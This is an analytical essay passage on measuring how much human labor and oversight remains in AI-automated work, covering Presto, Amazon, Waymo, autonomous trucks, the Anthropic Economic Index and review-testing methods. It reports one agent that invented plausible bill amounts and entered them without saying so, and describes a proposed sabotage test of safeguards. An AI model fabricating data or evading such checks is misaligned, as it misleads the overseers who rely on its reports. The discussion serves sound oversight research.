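People would be expected to keep handling exceptions. C.H. Robinson says its technology helps employees "manage exceptions", but it doesn't say there how many shipments need an employee to step in. The most relevant figure is for less-than-truckload (LTL) pickups that a carrier has missed. The company reports that AI agents have automated 95% of the checks on these pickups and reduced return trips by 42%.

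The 95% figure is the share of checks the agents perform, and it doesn't show how many problems they solve. Suppose carriers miss 1,000 pickups and the agents check on 950 of them. If 300 customers then need an employee to find another truck or calm an angry warehouse manager, people are still involved in at least 30% of the cases. The drop in return trips is better evidence that the agents save work, but it covers one kind of problem in one service.

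Shipments per person can't fill this gap, because very different changes produce the same gain. In this example, a broker's human time per shipment falls from 56 minutes to 40, close to C.H. Robinson's actual average for 2025. An exception adds two hours to the routine work.

| | Routine minutes per shipment | Exceptions per 100 shipments | Total hours per 100 shipments | Share of time spent on exceptions |
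|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 32 | 20 | 93 | 43% |
| AI halves the routine work | 16 | 20 | 67 | 60% |
| AI mostly prevents exceptions | 28 | 10 | 67 | 30% |
| AI does nearly all routine work but causes more exceptions | 4 | 30 | 67 | 90% |

Shipments per person rise by 40% in all three cases, but people step in on 10% of shipments in one case and 30% in another, so their jobs would feel very different. Even when exceptions are no more common than before, as in the second row, they take up more of the day because routine work has shrunk.

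Payroll figures suggest that the remaining jobs may have changed. Personnel costs per employee in North American trucking rose 22%, from about $102,000 in 2023 to $125,000 in 2025. As a result, personnel cost per shipment fell by only about 4%, although the number of employees per shipment fell by 21%. One would expect this if the company had automated junior employees' tasks and kept experienced people for difficult cases. But these costs also include bonuses, severance and a share of the company's stock awards, and profits rose strongly over the period. A log of each intervention, with its cause and the minutes it took, would show whether the cases had become harder.

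## Human labor that customers do not see

A log of interventions is complete only if it covers everyone who steps in, including people who work for an overseas supplier. The problem of contractors already came up with Klarna's staff figures and Amazon's packages per employee. It is more serious when a company presents a service as automated while people whom customers never see do part of the work. These people may not be on the company's payroll.

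### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation sold restaurants Presto Voice, an AI system that took drive-through orders. From November 2021 to January 2023, it told investors that the system completed 95% or more of orders without intervention. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), these rates accounted only for interventions by the restaurants' own staff.

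Restaurants began using the first version of Presto's own technology in September 2022. Software turned the customer's speech into text and showed it to an off-site worker, in a country such as the Philippines or India, who entered the order. Software then read the confirmation aloud to the customer. The system could not process any order without the worker. In June 2023, Presto began piloting a more advanced version at a few restaurants. It could complete some orders alone, but people still entered about 70% of orders.

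Presto disclosed this in stages.

| Date | What Presto said |
|---|---|
| October 2022 to May 2023 | Presto Voice eliminates human order taking |
| August 2023 | It takes over 95% of orders "without any human intervention" |
| October 11, 2023 | Off-site workers enter, review and correct orders (no share given) |
| November 17, 2023 | Over 70% of orders need a human worker |
| December 14, 2023 | The 70% applies to the few pilot restaurants; at most others it is 100% |

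The August claim comes from Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus*, and the rest comes from the SEC, which notes that Presto corrected its statements only after learning of the investigation. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. In the published figures, human involvement rose from under 5% to 100% at most restaurants within four months, although the work there had not changed.

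Even the November figure was misleading. Suppose the pilot restaurants took a tenth of all orders, and people entered 70% of the orders there and 100% elsewhere. People would then have entered 97% of all orders (0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 70%). "Over 70%" would be accurate, but few investors would have guessed that the share was so high.

In December Presto also reported that, on average, 85% of orders needed no intervention by restaurant staff. If that average held at a pilot restaurant, off-site workers entered 70 of every 100 orders and restaurant staff stepped in on 15. Between 15 and 30 orders involved no workers, depending on how often both groups worked on the same order. At a restaurant with the original version, every order involved a worker, but Presto could still have reported 85% because that figure covers only restaurant staff.

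The SEC's findings don't show how much labor the system saved. With the original version, any saving depended on how long an off-site worker spent on each order compared with a restaurant employee, and the SEC doesn't report those times. An off-site worker serving several restaurants may spend less time waiting for the next car, so total hours could have fallen. Presto warned investors in a securities filing that it might suffer if it could not "optimize the number of human agents" behind the product.

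Presto later announced Pure AI, a feature that sends orders the AI can't complete straight to restaurant staff. Presto expected staff to intervene less often than before. But if a restaurant had counted only off-site work, its measured human share would have dropped to zero when it switched, even though its own employees were now handling the orders the AI couldn't complete.

A better measure would count help from anyone. Arc, a newer drive-through company, says its AI gets more than 95% of orders right on its own. Fortune (2026) reports that one of Arc's checks is whether the AI finished without any human help. If Arc counts off-site help, this check measures the rate that Presto's investors thought Presto was reporting.

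### Amazon's Just Walk Out stores

Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and sensors to work out what shoppers take from the shelves, so they can leave without checking out. In April 2024 Amazon said it was removing the system from its American grocery stores (Del Rey, 2024, *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*). Around the same time, an earlier report by the news site The Information got wide attention. According to a summary of that report in *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-2022, against a target of 20 to 50. More than 1,000 remote employees labeled video for training and reviewed cases in which the system had failed.

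Amazon (2024) called reports that people watched shoppers remotely "erroneous". It said its staff label and annotate shopping data to improve the software and don't watch live video to generate receipts. Amazon also called the 70% figure inaccurate, according to Pixel Envy's *Amazon’s ‘Just Walk Out’ Technology Is an Illusion*. Sumability's *Amazon's Just Walk Out cashierless tech still relies heavily on human reviewers*, a weak source, reports that Amazon said reviewers validated a small portion of purchases.

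Both sides therefore agree that people checked some purchases, but not on how many. Amazon doesn't seem to have published the share. The two accounts may also describe different years, and reviewers could have checked most sales in 2022 but few by 2024. The figure of 700 reviews per 1,000 sales doesn't necessarily mean that people reviewed 70% of sales, though many outlets reported it that way. If a reviewed sale needed two reviews on average, the share was 35%.

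Amazon's denial is also narrower than it sounds, because it neither rules out nor confirms that staff checked bills after shoppers left. *Amazon denies ‘Just Walk Out’ tech relies on humans watching on CCTV* suggests that staff probably did this by reviewing recordings. Shoppers get their receipt by email after they leave, so somebody has time to check a recording and correct the software's draft receipt before it goes out.

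Gizmodo wrote that the cashiers had simply moved off-site. Whether that is fair depends on how long each review took, which nobody has reported. If a cashier needs a minute per sale, 1,000 sales take 16.7 hours. If each of the 700 reviews took 20 seconds, reviewers worked 3.9 hours, or 23% of the cashier's time. If each took 90 seconds, they worked 17.5 hours, more than the cashier.

### Finishing a sale and training the software

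Amazon's reply depends on distinguishing work that completes a customer's purchase from work that improves the system. Suppose the cameras in a shop lose track of a sandwich. A reviewer watches the recording and adds the sandwich to the bill. The next day, a colleague checks 200 finished visits to measure how often bills are wrong. A third person outlines sandwiches in old video so that the next version of the software will recognize them. Of the three, only the reviewer affects whether that customer's bill is correct.

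All three jobs can count as remaining labor, but they belong in different parts of the account.

| Work | How to count it | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Completing or correcting a purchase | As time spent on that case | Event log showing who acted, on which case and for how long |
| Auditing finished purchases | As review | List of audited cases, with the auditors' hours |
| Labeling that keeps the service at its present standard | As upkeep | Contractor hours, split by purpose |
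| Labeling to build the first version or add a new ability | As development, outside the recurring total | Contractor hours, split by purpose |
| Waiting on duty for the next request | As part of running the service | Shift rosters |

The two kinds of labeling are hard to separate. A shop changes its products and packaging all the time, so some labeling, which counts as upkeep, will probably continue as long as the shop is open. A useful test is whether the work would have to continue if the company stopped trying to improve the software.

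When the reviewer adds the sandwich to the bill, the correction may also become training data. It should count once, as work on the purchase, because the customer's bill depended on it. A company that wants its service to look automated has a reason to call the whole job labeling. An event log would settle the question by showing whether the person acted before the receipt went out or changed the bill afterwards.

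Event logs leave out waiting, breaks and supervision. Contractor hours include them but don't show what people were doing, so an accurate account needs both. A restaurant or shop that buys the service from a supplier may have neither, unless its contract requires the supplier to share them.

### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published more about its remote staff than Presto or Amazon did. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of February 17, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating the industry, Waymo said that about half of the assistants are in the Philippines, where it supervises them through outside vendors.

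The assistants don't watch the cars continuously. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, and the next free assistant answers, usually within seconds. The assistant may check whether the cabin is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle, and the car's software decides whether to follow the advice. Waymo says nobody can drive its cars remotely. A specially trained team in the United States could prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never done so outside training. Tesla does let its remote staff drive a car, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort.

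Waymo's figures are enough to estimate the labor. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week, so each ride takes at most about 1.8 minutes of an assistant's time, including waiting. The cars cover about 10 miles per ride, counting the distance they drive empty. At an average of 20 mph, a human driver would need 30 minutes. Remote assistance would then retain about 6% of the driver's labor. (Seventy on duty also means more than 70 jobs. With 40-hour weeks, it takes almost 300 people to fill the shifts.)

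The staffing ratio measures how much labor Waymo keeps available, but measuring how dependent the cars are on that labor requires knowing how often they request help. Suppose 1,500 of the cars are on the road, and each gets one answer an hour that takes an assistant 30 seconds. On average, 12.5 assistants would be busy. If each car got five answers an hour, 62.5 would be busy. Seventy people could cover either level of demand, although the second would leave little slack for a busy evening.

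With 70 people for 3,000 vehicles, the cars drive unaided most of the time, if each assistant helps one car at a time. This ratio does not establish that the system handles the vast majority of driving situations without asking for help, an argument that Human Progress reproduces. The assistants' 11,760 hours a week come to more than 10 seconds for every mile driven, enough in principle for a short answer on every mile. Regulation can also determine the ratio. China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, and when it relaxed the rule, companies could cut staff without improving their cars.

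A request rate would need a careful definition too. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an assistant answers, so counting requests would overstate the help they get. Counting answers would be better, and counting only the answers that changed what the car did would be better still. Waymo logs every interaction and could calculate all three. It told Senator Edward J. Markey that requests per mile had fallen materially, but withheld the rate as a trade secret. All seven companies Markey asked refused to disclose how often their remote staff help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

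A few seconds of remote advice add almost nothing to the hours of human labor but can affect the most important decision of a trip. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

The ratio also leaves out most of the people who keep the taxis running. Waymo describes its assistants as a small portion of the staff who support the fleet, alongside mechanics, security guards and the people who prepare cars for passengers. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed a worker at one of its depots. Taxi drivers often clean and refuel their own cars, so a comparison with a driver's full working day should include the hours depot workers spend on these tasks. Building the depots is more like installation. By August Waymo had expanded to 15 US cities, up from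 six in February, and its cars kept encountering situations they were not prepared to handle, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). The February ratio may therefore no longer hold.

### Remote help for driverless trucks

At least one autonomous truck company, PlusAI, publishes how often remote staff help its trucks. It is testing the trucks for a commercial launch planned for 2027. The table combines figures from PlusAI (2025) and PlusAI (2026).

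| | Second half of 2024 | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips without remote assistance | 69% | 76% | 79% | 85.2% |
| Miles driven autonomously | 97% | 98% | 99.2% | 99.8% |

The share of trips that needed remote help fell from 31% to 14.8%, without an obvious jump. The two rows look very different because one counts trips and the other counts miles. In 1,000 trips of 200 miles each, the latest figures would mean that 148 trips needed remote help, but that the software drove all but 400 of the 200,000 miles. A truck can also receive advice while it drives itself, and the mileage figure doesn't count that help. Neither row shows how many minutes the help took. These are also test results, so they may not predict results in paid service.

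Companies that already haul freight without drivers disclose less. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Markey that the trucking company Aurora's remote specialists can only advise its trucks, but did not say how many specialists there are or how often they help. Kodiak's *KDK Q4 2025 Earnings Call* reports that its trucks had done more than 10,700 hours of paid work with nobody in the cab by the end of 2025, "without continuous remote monitoring". That wording does not rule out help on request, however frequent.

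Aurora's older figures cover only on-site support. *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations* reports that over 80% of loads on Aurora's route between Dallas and Houston needed no such support as of late 2024. Those loads could include one that needed an hour of remote advice.

A truck described as "driverless" can also have a person in it. Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports 370,000 driverless miles by April, then describes a forthcoming fleet that will run "without a partner-requested observer". At least some of the earlier trucks therefore seem to have carried an observer. If so, the software drove, but a person still spent the whole trip in the truck. Aurora has since launched the new fleet with nobody behind the wheel.

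A driverless truck still needs someone to refuel it. In pilots that Aurora (2026) described to investors, truck stop staff do this. Their time is part of the labor each trip requires, but it appears only on the truck stop's payroll.

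## What the measures capture and what they miss

The companies in these cases measure human involvement in about a dozen ways. The table gives likely reasons each of the main measures could change even if people stayed as involved as before.

| Measure | What it counts | What it tracks | What can move it by itself | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained labor share | Human time per case, compared with before AI | Labor | Harder cases; work that moves to a contractor with no timesheets | Employer and contractors |
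| Headcount | Employees | Labor, with a delay | Sales growth; a switch between contractors and employees | Employer; public for many listed companies |
| Output per employee | Shipments or packages divided by staff | Labor | Outsourcing; a shift to quicker jobs | Employer; partly public |
| Staff equivalent | AI's cases times the minutes a person would need | Labor avoided, by estimate | A new estimate of those minutes | Company using the AI |
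| Case coverage | Cases that AI completes without a person | Labor, loosely | Customers who give up; a new definition of "resolved" | Company and AI supplier |
| AI authorship share | Lines or characters of new code | Who wrote the code | Extra code that nobody would have written by hand | Software company |
| Agent hours per human hour | Running time of agents | Use of AI | Agents that wait or run in parallel | Company and AI supplier |
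| Human share of decisions | Meaningful choices in a session | Decisions | A classifier that divides the work more finely | AI supplier |
| Adherence and override | Recommendations that staff follow or reject | Decisions | Better recommendations | Employer and software supplier |
| Approvals and interventions | Permissions, corrections and takeovers | Supervision | A new default setting; a different mix of tasks | AI supplier |
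| Remote assistance | Helpers per vehicle, or trips that need help | Supervision and labor | New staffing rules; easier routes | Operator |

Outsiders can check some of the labor measures, but headcount responds slowly. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. This matches Raymond and Dillon's finding that hiring fell without a detectable change in headcount.

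Most of the data on decisions and supervision is in logs owned by the company that sells or runs the AI, which also chooses what to publish. These logs also cover only part of the job. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users use the tool for an average of 20 hours a week, so even a complete log would cover only half of a 40-hour week.

### Metrics designed for AI companies

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for companies that use AI to develop AI. Several track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. The gap can widen even when people review more work. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, engineers probably gave more pull requests a substantive review, but the number that needed one grew much faster.

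One metric is how researchers spend their time. Software would record the screen and sort the activity into categories, such as writing code, designing experiments, prompting an AI system and reviewing its output. A shift from coding and design to prompting and review would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss thinking done away from the computer, and it can't measure how tiring an hour of review is. The same metric would work in almost any office. For the luggage insurer, it would provide the two numbers that are hardest to get, which are the hours handlers spend on escalated claims and the hours they spend checking the agent's work.

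The capital share is spending on computing power as a percentage of all research spending, including salaries. It should rise as AI takes over work from people. Companies can calculate it easily from their accounts, but a bigger training run or a change in computing prices also affects it.

The price problem could be worse in an ordinary firm. Suppose the insurer pays its handlers $30,000 a month and its AI supplier $3,000, so AI accounts for 9% of the total. If the supplier halves its price, the share falls to 5%. If the insurer then halves the handlers' hours, the share returns to 9%, even though there is half as much human labor as before.

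To measure whether oversight works, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies look back at a random sample of AI outputs and record what kind of review each one had, what defects it contained, how serious they were and when someone found them. An insurer could do this with claim payouts. But people tend to review the riskiest work most closely, so thoroughly reviewed claims might contain more errors than the rest, making review look harmful. The insurer could avoid this problem by choosing at random which claims get a full review.

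A permission list sets out which actions an AI system may take alone and which need a person's approval. It is easier to compile because any firm that uses agents has already made these choices. If the insurer raises the agent's payment limit from $500 to $1,000, the change appears on the list the same day, perhaps months before it affects anyone's hours. Chan and colleagues warn that actual practice may differ from the list, since exceptions can be easy to get and approval can be perfunctory.

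They would also attach a short survey to major decisions, asking whether AI proposed the options, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted nearly unchanged. Most large firms could do this with their existing sign-off forms. Some of the other metrics, such as gains in computing efficiency, matter mainly to companies that train AI models.

### Judging the whole workflow

In their September 2026 white paper, Wu and colleagues use the workflow as the unit of measurement and judge it against six conditions. Three apply from the start: the benefits must exceed all the costs of review, exceptions and repair; people must have meaningful control; and someone must be responsible for errors and recovery. The other three, which take years to assess, are that staff keep learning, junior people still have a way into the profession, and the jobs still have a purpose.

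Meaningful human control requires people to have the competence, time, information and authority for substantive review. They must also be able to keep the agent within its assigned scope and continue the work when the system is down. An insurer would lack this control if nobody could settle a claim without the agent, even if its handlers reviewed every payout carefully.

How much control a task needs depends on whether a qualified person can check the result, whether someone can correct a mistake before it does serious harm, and what happens if the decision is wrong. The insurer can easily check a $40 payment for an umbrella, and a mistake would do little harm. If it wrongly rejects a claim from a traveler whose medicine was in the suitcase, the mistake is much harder to correct in time.

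Wu and colleagues argue that reviewers need regular practice on real cases and regular contact with the AI's failures to stay competent. Junior staff learn to judge other people's work by doing the tasks that are easiest to hand over to AI. Some Anthropic employees worry about losing the skills needed to write and critique code.

The record for each workflow would cover what the agents may do, where people step in, how the process worked before AI, significant errors, total human effort and the effects on staff skills. It would include most of what the cases lack. But many firms no longer have a process without AI to use as a baseline. Wu and colleagues also leave it to each sector to set thresholds, so their framework doesn't specify how many errors a reviewer has to catch before the control counts as meaningful.

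### The Anthropic Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index, which uses a Claude model to classify samples of conversations, is the longest public series on automation and augmentation. The percentages in the table are for Claude's chat application.

| Period | Augmentation | Automation | Notes on method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 57%, later restated as 56% | 41% | |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | New classifier |
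| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | |
| February 2026 | Slightly higher | | One-week sample, February 5–12 |
| June 2026 report | No overall share in the main text | | Continuous sampling; chat combined with Cowork, an agent for office work |

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that in August, automation exceeded augmentation for the first time. That result depends on which Claude model classified the conversations. When they reran the August conversations with the previous classifier, automation came to 45%, which probably means augmentation was still ahead. Automation had risen since January by either method, but the change of classifier may have caused the crossover.

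Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) found in the next edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that automation fell by four percentage points between August and November, which equals the difference between the two classifiers. They suggest that new features such as memory and file creation encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively, but they still think the underlying trend is toward automation.

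The slight rise in augmentation by February 2026 is also ambiguous. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* for that month, coding was moving out of the chat application and into more automated tools, which could make the remaining conversations look more collaborative even if nobody had changed how they work. The users also changed, with coursework falling from 19% of conversations to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on winter break.

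Business use through the API, the interface for building Claude into other software, was far more automated, at 77% in August 2025. That figure fell sharply by February, as Claude Code grew to a large share of the sampled API traffic. Claude Code splits a job into many small requests, and the classifier labels each one separately. The drop may therefore reflect a change in the sample more than a change in how businesses use AI.

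In its June 2026 report, Anthropic compared how much Claude decides by itself in different products, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored an average of 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork conversations. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kind of task, and the rest from a different mix of tasks. This breakdown is more useful than a single share because it separates differences in how much people delegate from differences in the tasks themselves. The June report seems to be the latest, since Anthropic's data page still gave June 26 as its last update in mid-November.

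The index counts conversations, not hours. Appel and colleagues have tried to get closer to labor with a measure called effective AI coverage, the percentage of a worker's day that Claude could successfully perform. It is the sum, over all the tasks in a job, of

share of working time spent on the task × Claude's success rate at it

As with case coverage, counting tasks can badly misstate the hours involved. Claude covers only two of a data entry clerk's nine tasks, but one of them takes up most of the day, so effective coverage is high. For microbiologists, Claude covers half the tasks but not the hours at the laboratory bench. Effective coverage also describes only what Claude could do, and clerks may still be doing all of that work themselves.

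### From building to reviewing

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI changes the steps people take. The researchers hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks such as analyzing attendance data or designing a company's web page. The freelancers could use any tools they liked, and the researchers recorded their screens and every click and keystroke. A language model then grouped these actions into steps and matched the steps across people doing the same task.

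| How people worked | Match with people who used no AI | Speed compared with people who used no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 84.0% | |
| AI for single steps | 76.8% | 24.3% faster |
| AI for the whole task | 40.3% | 17.7% slower |

People who gave AI the whole task spent much of their time reviewing and debugging its work instead of building something themselves. A log would have recorded these tasks as automated, although they took longer than before.

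About a quarter of the workflows involved AI, and three-quarters of those used it only for single steps, so the last row is based on only about three people who handed over a whole task. Wang and colleagues add that these people may already have been less skilled. AI agents have also improved a great deal since 2025, so the slowdown is a poor guide to current tools.

The shift toward reviewing and managing does appear in newer and larger data. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that agents' interactive hours at the company outnumbered employees' hours by six to one in August 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the share of interactive Claude sessions that employees devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions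 waiting for a person. If the agent hours include that waiting, agents worked only 1.2 hours for each employee hour.

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists the results by department: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who read for 40 hours would get through about 9% of their agents' weekly output.

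424 hours is more review than the work requires, because nobody needs to read every word an agent produces. Any firm can do this calculation in an afternoon. If reading all the output would take more hours than the staff have, they can't be reading all of it, even if they have approved every item.

### Testing whether review is substantive

The most direct test is to plant errors and count how many reviewers catch, as Anthropic did by placing dangerous commands among its permission requests. Chan and colleagues propose a similar test in which an AI company instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments in a controlled setting and measures how often the company's safeguards detect the sabotage.

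Planted errors should resemble the AI's real mistakes. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, an agent that couldn't read scanned bills made up plausible amounts and entered them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. This is a good kind of error to plant because a reviewer would catch it only by opening the bills, whereas a reviewer would notice a spreadsheet full of error messages at a glance.

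The catch rate is also imprecise when few errors are planted. If reviewers catch 30 out of 40, the rate is 75%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. A firm that plants 40 errors a quarter can detect a collapse in review but not a slight decline.

Override rates are informative only if the firm knows when the AI was wrong. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 10% of cases. One reviewer overrides 82% of its wrong recommendations and 2% of its right ones. Another overrides 10% of all recommendations at random. Both have an override rate of 10%, but the second reviewer contributes nothing. To tell them apart, the firm needs someone to decide a sample of cases without seeing the AI's answers. Seeing them first would bias that person's decisions toward the AI's, which is why Wu and colleagues want researchers to do the initial coding of survey answers themselves.

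Time per decision can show that a review was too short, but not that it was good. At 250 words a minute, a 500-word claim takes two minutes to read. A claims handler who approves it after 20 seconds hasn't read it all, while one who takes ten minutes may have been on the phone. The share of impossibly fast approvals is therefore more useful than the average time.

The last test is to have staff work without the AI. This happened by accident during the call center's outages, but a firm can do it deliberately by giving staff a random set of cases and comparing their speed and accuracy with earlier results. The set should include the easy cases that the AI normally completes, because staff no longer practice on them. For people who joined after the AI arrived, their first test without it has to serve as the baseline.

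This test can also provide the independent decisions that the override test needs. If a handler settles 80 claims without seeing the agent's answers, the firm learns how well the handler works alone. If a senior colleague then resolves the claims on which the handler and the agent disagree, the firm also learns how often the agent was wrong.

### Measures to collect every quarter

The luggage insurer could combine these tests with its labor figures. In an invented example, it receives 3,000 claims a quarter. The agent settles 2,400 of them, and a handler checks each settlement before payment. The example leaves out upkeep and contractors, which a real account should include.

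| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case coverage | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Claims that customers reopen | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Human minutes per claim (30 before AI) | 16.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.0 |
| Average minutes per check | 2.25 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Checks too short to read the claim | 5% | 20% | 45% | 75% |
| Planted errors caught, out of 40 | 32 | 28 | 22 | 16 |
| Claims settled correctly without AI, out of 80 | 76 | 76 | 75 | 76 |

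Case coverage doesn't change, and the retained labor share improves, falling from 54% to 50%. Customers don't complain more, because people rarely reopen a claim that paid them too much. Only the measures of review show that something has gone wrong. The fall from 32 to 28 planted errors caught could be chance, but the fall to 16 almost certainly isn't.

If the agent gets 5% of its claims wrong, or 120 a quarter, and handlers catch real errors as often as planted ones, 24 wrong payouts get through in the first quarter and 72 in the fourth. If each costs the insurer $300, the extra 48 cost $14,400 a quarter. The shorter checks save 60 hours of work, worth $2,400 at $40 an hour.

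The bottom row helps identify the cause. Handlers can still settle claims correctly by themselves, so they haven't lost the skill. They have stopped checking carefully, perhaps because 95% of what they see is fine. The insurer might do better to have them check 600 of the riskiest claims properly than glance at 2,400. If the figures in the bottom row had fallen too, the handlers would need practice.

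The insurer should also keep a dated copy of the agent's permission list. Otherwise, a higher payment limit in the third quarter could look like a change in the handlers' behavior.

### Cost, surveillance and gaming

These tests take about 45 hours a quarter. Planting 40 errors takes 10 hours if each one takes 15 minutes, settling 80 claims without AI takes about 30, and resolving the disagreements might take another five. The total is about 7% of the 690 hours a quarter that the agent saved at first. A firm with a tenth of the claims would save only 69 hours and spend 45 of them on testing, so it would do better to test once a year or share a testing service with similar firms.

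One quarter's sample is also too small to measure the agent's own error rate. If the rate were 5%, a sample of 80 claims would contain about four errors, but finding two or seven would not be unusual. After a year, the insurer would have 320 claims and could estimate the rate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

The measures that reveal most about human work require watching people closely. Wang and colleagues recorded an average of more than 5,800 raw actions per person, and Chan and colleagues expect their time-tracking software to raise privacy concerns. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the employment study at Anthropic described private work as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged in an AI-heavy workplace". Employees who know that only logged work counts may stop having the informal conversations in which they admit they are unsure.

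A firm can limit the intrusion by tracking time for one week a quarter, deleting the recordings once it has sorted them, and reporting results only for teams. Team-level reporting protects people less in small teams. The insurer needs only three handlers, so a manager could easily guess who missed the planted errors. Keeping the results out of performance reviews is safer and also gives handlers less reason to cheat.

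Handlers whose pay depended on catching planted errors could catch every one by rejecting anything unusual, so the firm must also count the correct claims they block. If they had a target for time per check, they would leave the claim open while they did something else. Managers can game the figures too. A manager who has to raise case coverage can make it harder for customers to reach a person, and one who has to reduce overrides can forbid them. Gaming a measure is harder when it is paired with another that would get worse as a result. For example, the firm should report coverage alongside the number of customers who come back through another channel.

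Companies may also misreport the results to outsiders. Chan and colleagues worry that AI developers will understate how much they automate to avoid government intervention, while a company selling an AI product has an incentive to overstate it. They recommend that independent organizations check the figures or collect them with standard methods. At the insurer, an outside auditor could plant a few dozen errors of its own and compare the catch rate with the one the company reports, without seeing any individual handler's record.

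## Whether human involvement falls gradually or in steps

The luggage insurer's handlers caught 32 of 40 planted errors in the first quarter and 16 in the fourth. Figures from the two quarters in between show that the decline was slow. With only the first and last figures, the insurer couldn't have told it from a sudden collapse. The difference matters because a slow decline gives managers time to notice and staff time to retrain.

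### The shapes in the published figures

A gradual trend is a rise or fall at a fairly steady rate. In a change of slope, the series starts to move faster or slower without jumping. A step change is a lasting jump in level over a short period, and a reversal is a lasting return toward an earlier level. "Short" and "lasting" need numbers. A firm with weekly figures might count a change as a step if the level moves by at least 10% within four weeks and stays there for the next twelve. The burst of long Claude Code turns after the release of Opus 4.7 would not count as a step because it was temporary.

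| Pattern | Series | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual trend | Call center staff's adherence to AI suggestions | Good: monthly records of individuals |
| Gradual trend | PlusAI truck trips that needed remote help | Fair: four half-year figures |
| Change of slope | Code merged per Anthropic engineer, in 2025 and again in 2026 | Fair: quarterly figures can hide short jumps |
| Step change | A call center worker's speed after getting the AI tool | Good: many workers with different start dates |
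| Step change | Klarna's case coverage, from zero to two-thirds in a month | Fair: the company's own count |
| Reversal | Salesforce's handoffs to staff, from 1% to about 5% | Fair: a deliberate change |
| Reversal | Klarna's return to hiring human support staff | Weak: no count of hours |
| Possibly just a new definition | Automated share of chats in the Anthropic Economic Index | The classifier changed |
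| Too few points to tell | Google's AI authorship share (four), C.H. Robinson's trucking staff per shipment (three), OpenAI's agent workdays and Salesforce's support staff (two each) | |

Only one step in the table, the call center worker's, is a measured change in human labor. It cut the time per issue by about 12%. Klarna's step changed who handled the chats, and its effect on staff hours is unknown.

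### Reasons to expect a gradual decline

People learn slowly how often an AI system makes mistakes. If someone has checked n results and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. A claims handler who has seen 60 correct settlements in a row can rule out an error rate above 5%, but needs 300 to rule out one above 1%. A careful person would gradually check less, which is consistent with experienced Claude Code users auto-approving more of their sessions. Trust can disappear much faster, possibly after a single disastrous payout.

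AI's abilities may also improve across many tasks at once. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two ways AI could improve. In a crashing wave, AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at a narrow set of tasks. In a rising tide, it gets somewhat better at almost everything.

To find out which is happening, the researchers started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. They kept 11,536 tasks that involve text and on which a language model could plausibly save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 wrote short, realistic scenarios for each task, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 responded to them. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the responses from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant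 a manager would accept the response as minimally sufficient without edits.

The July 2026 edition covers more than 6,000 of the tasks and over 60,000 ratings. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, their success rate on most text-based tasks will reach 88–97% by 2030.

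The main evidence for a rising tide is that task length had little effect on success. In the first edition, from March, Mertens and colleagues found that making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate only from 60% to about 52%. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. The AI evaluation group METR had found that success fell much faster with length on research and software tasks. Mertens and colleagues re-estimated METR's curve and found it more than three times as steep as their own.

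Suppose new models can handle tasks ten times as long as before with the same success rate. On the flat curve, the success rate on a task that AI used to complete half the time rises to 58%. On METR's curve it rises to 75%, which a worker would find much more sudden. METR's tasks usually have a definite right answer, which may explain part of the difference.

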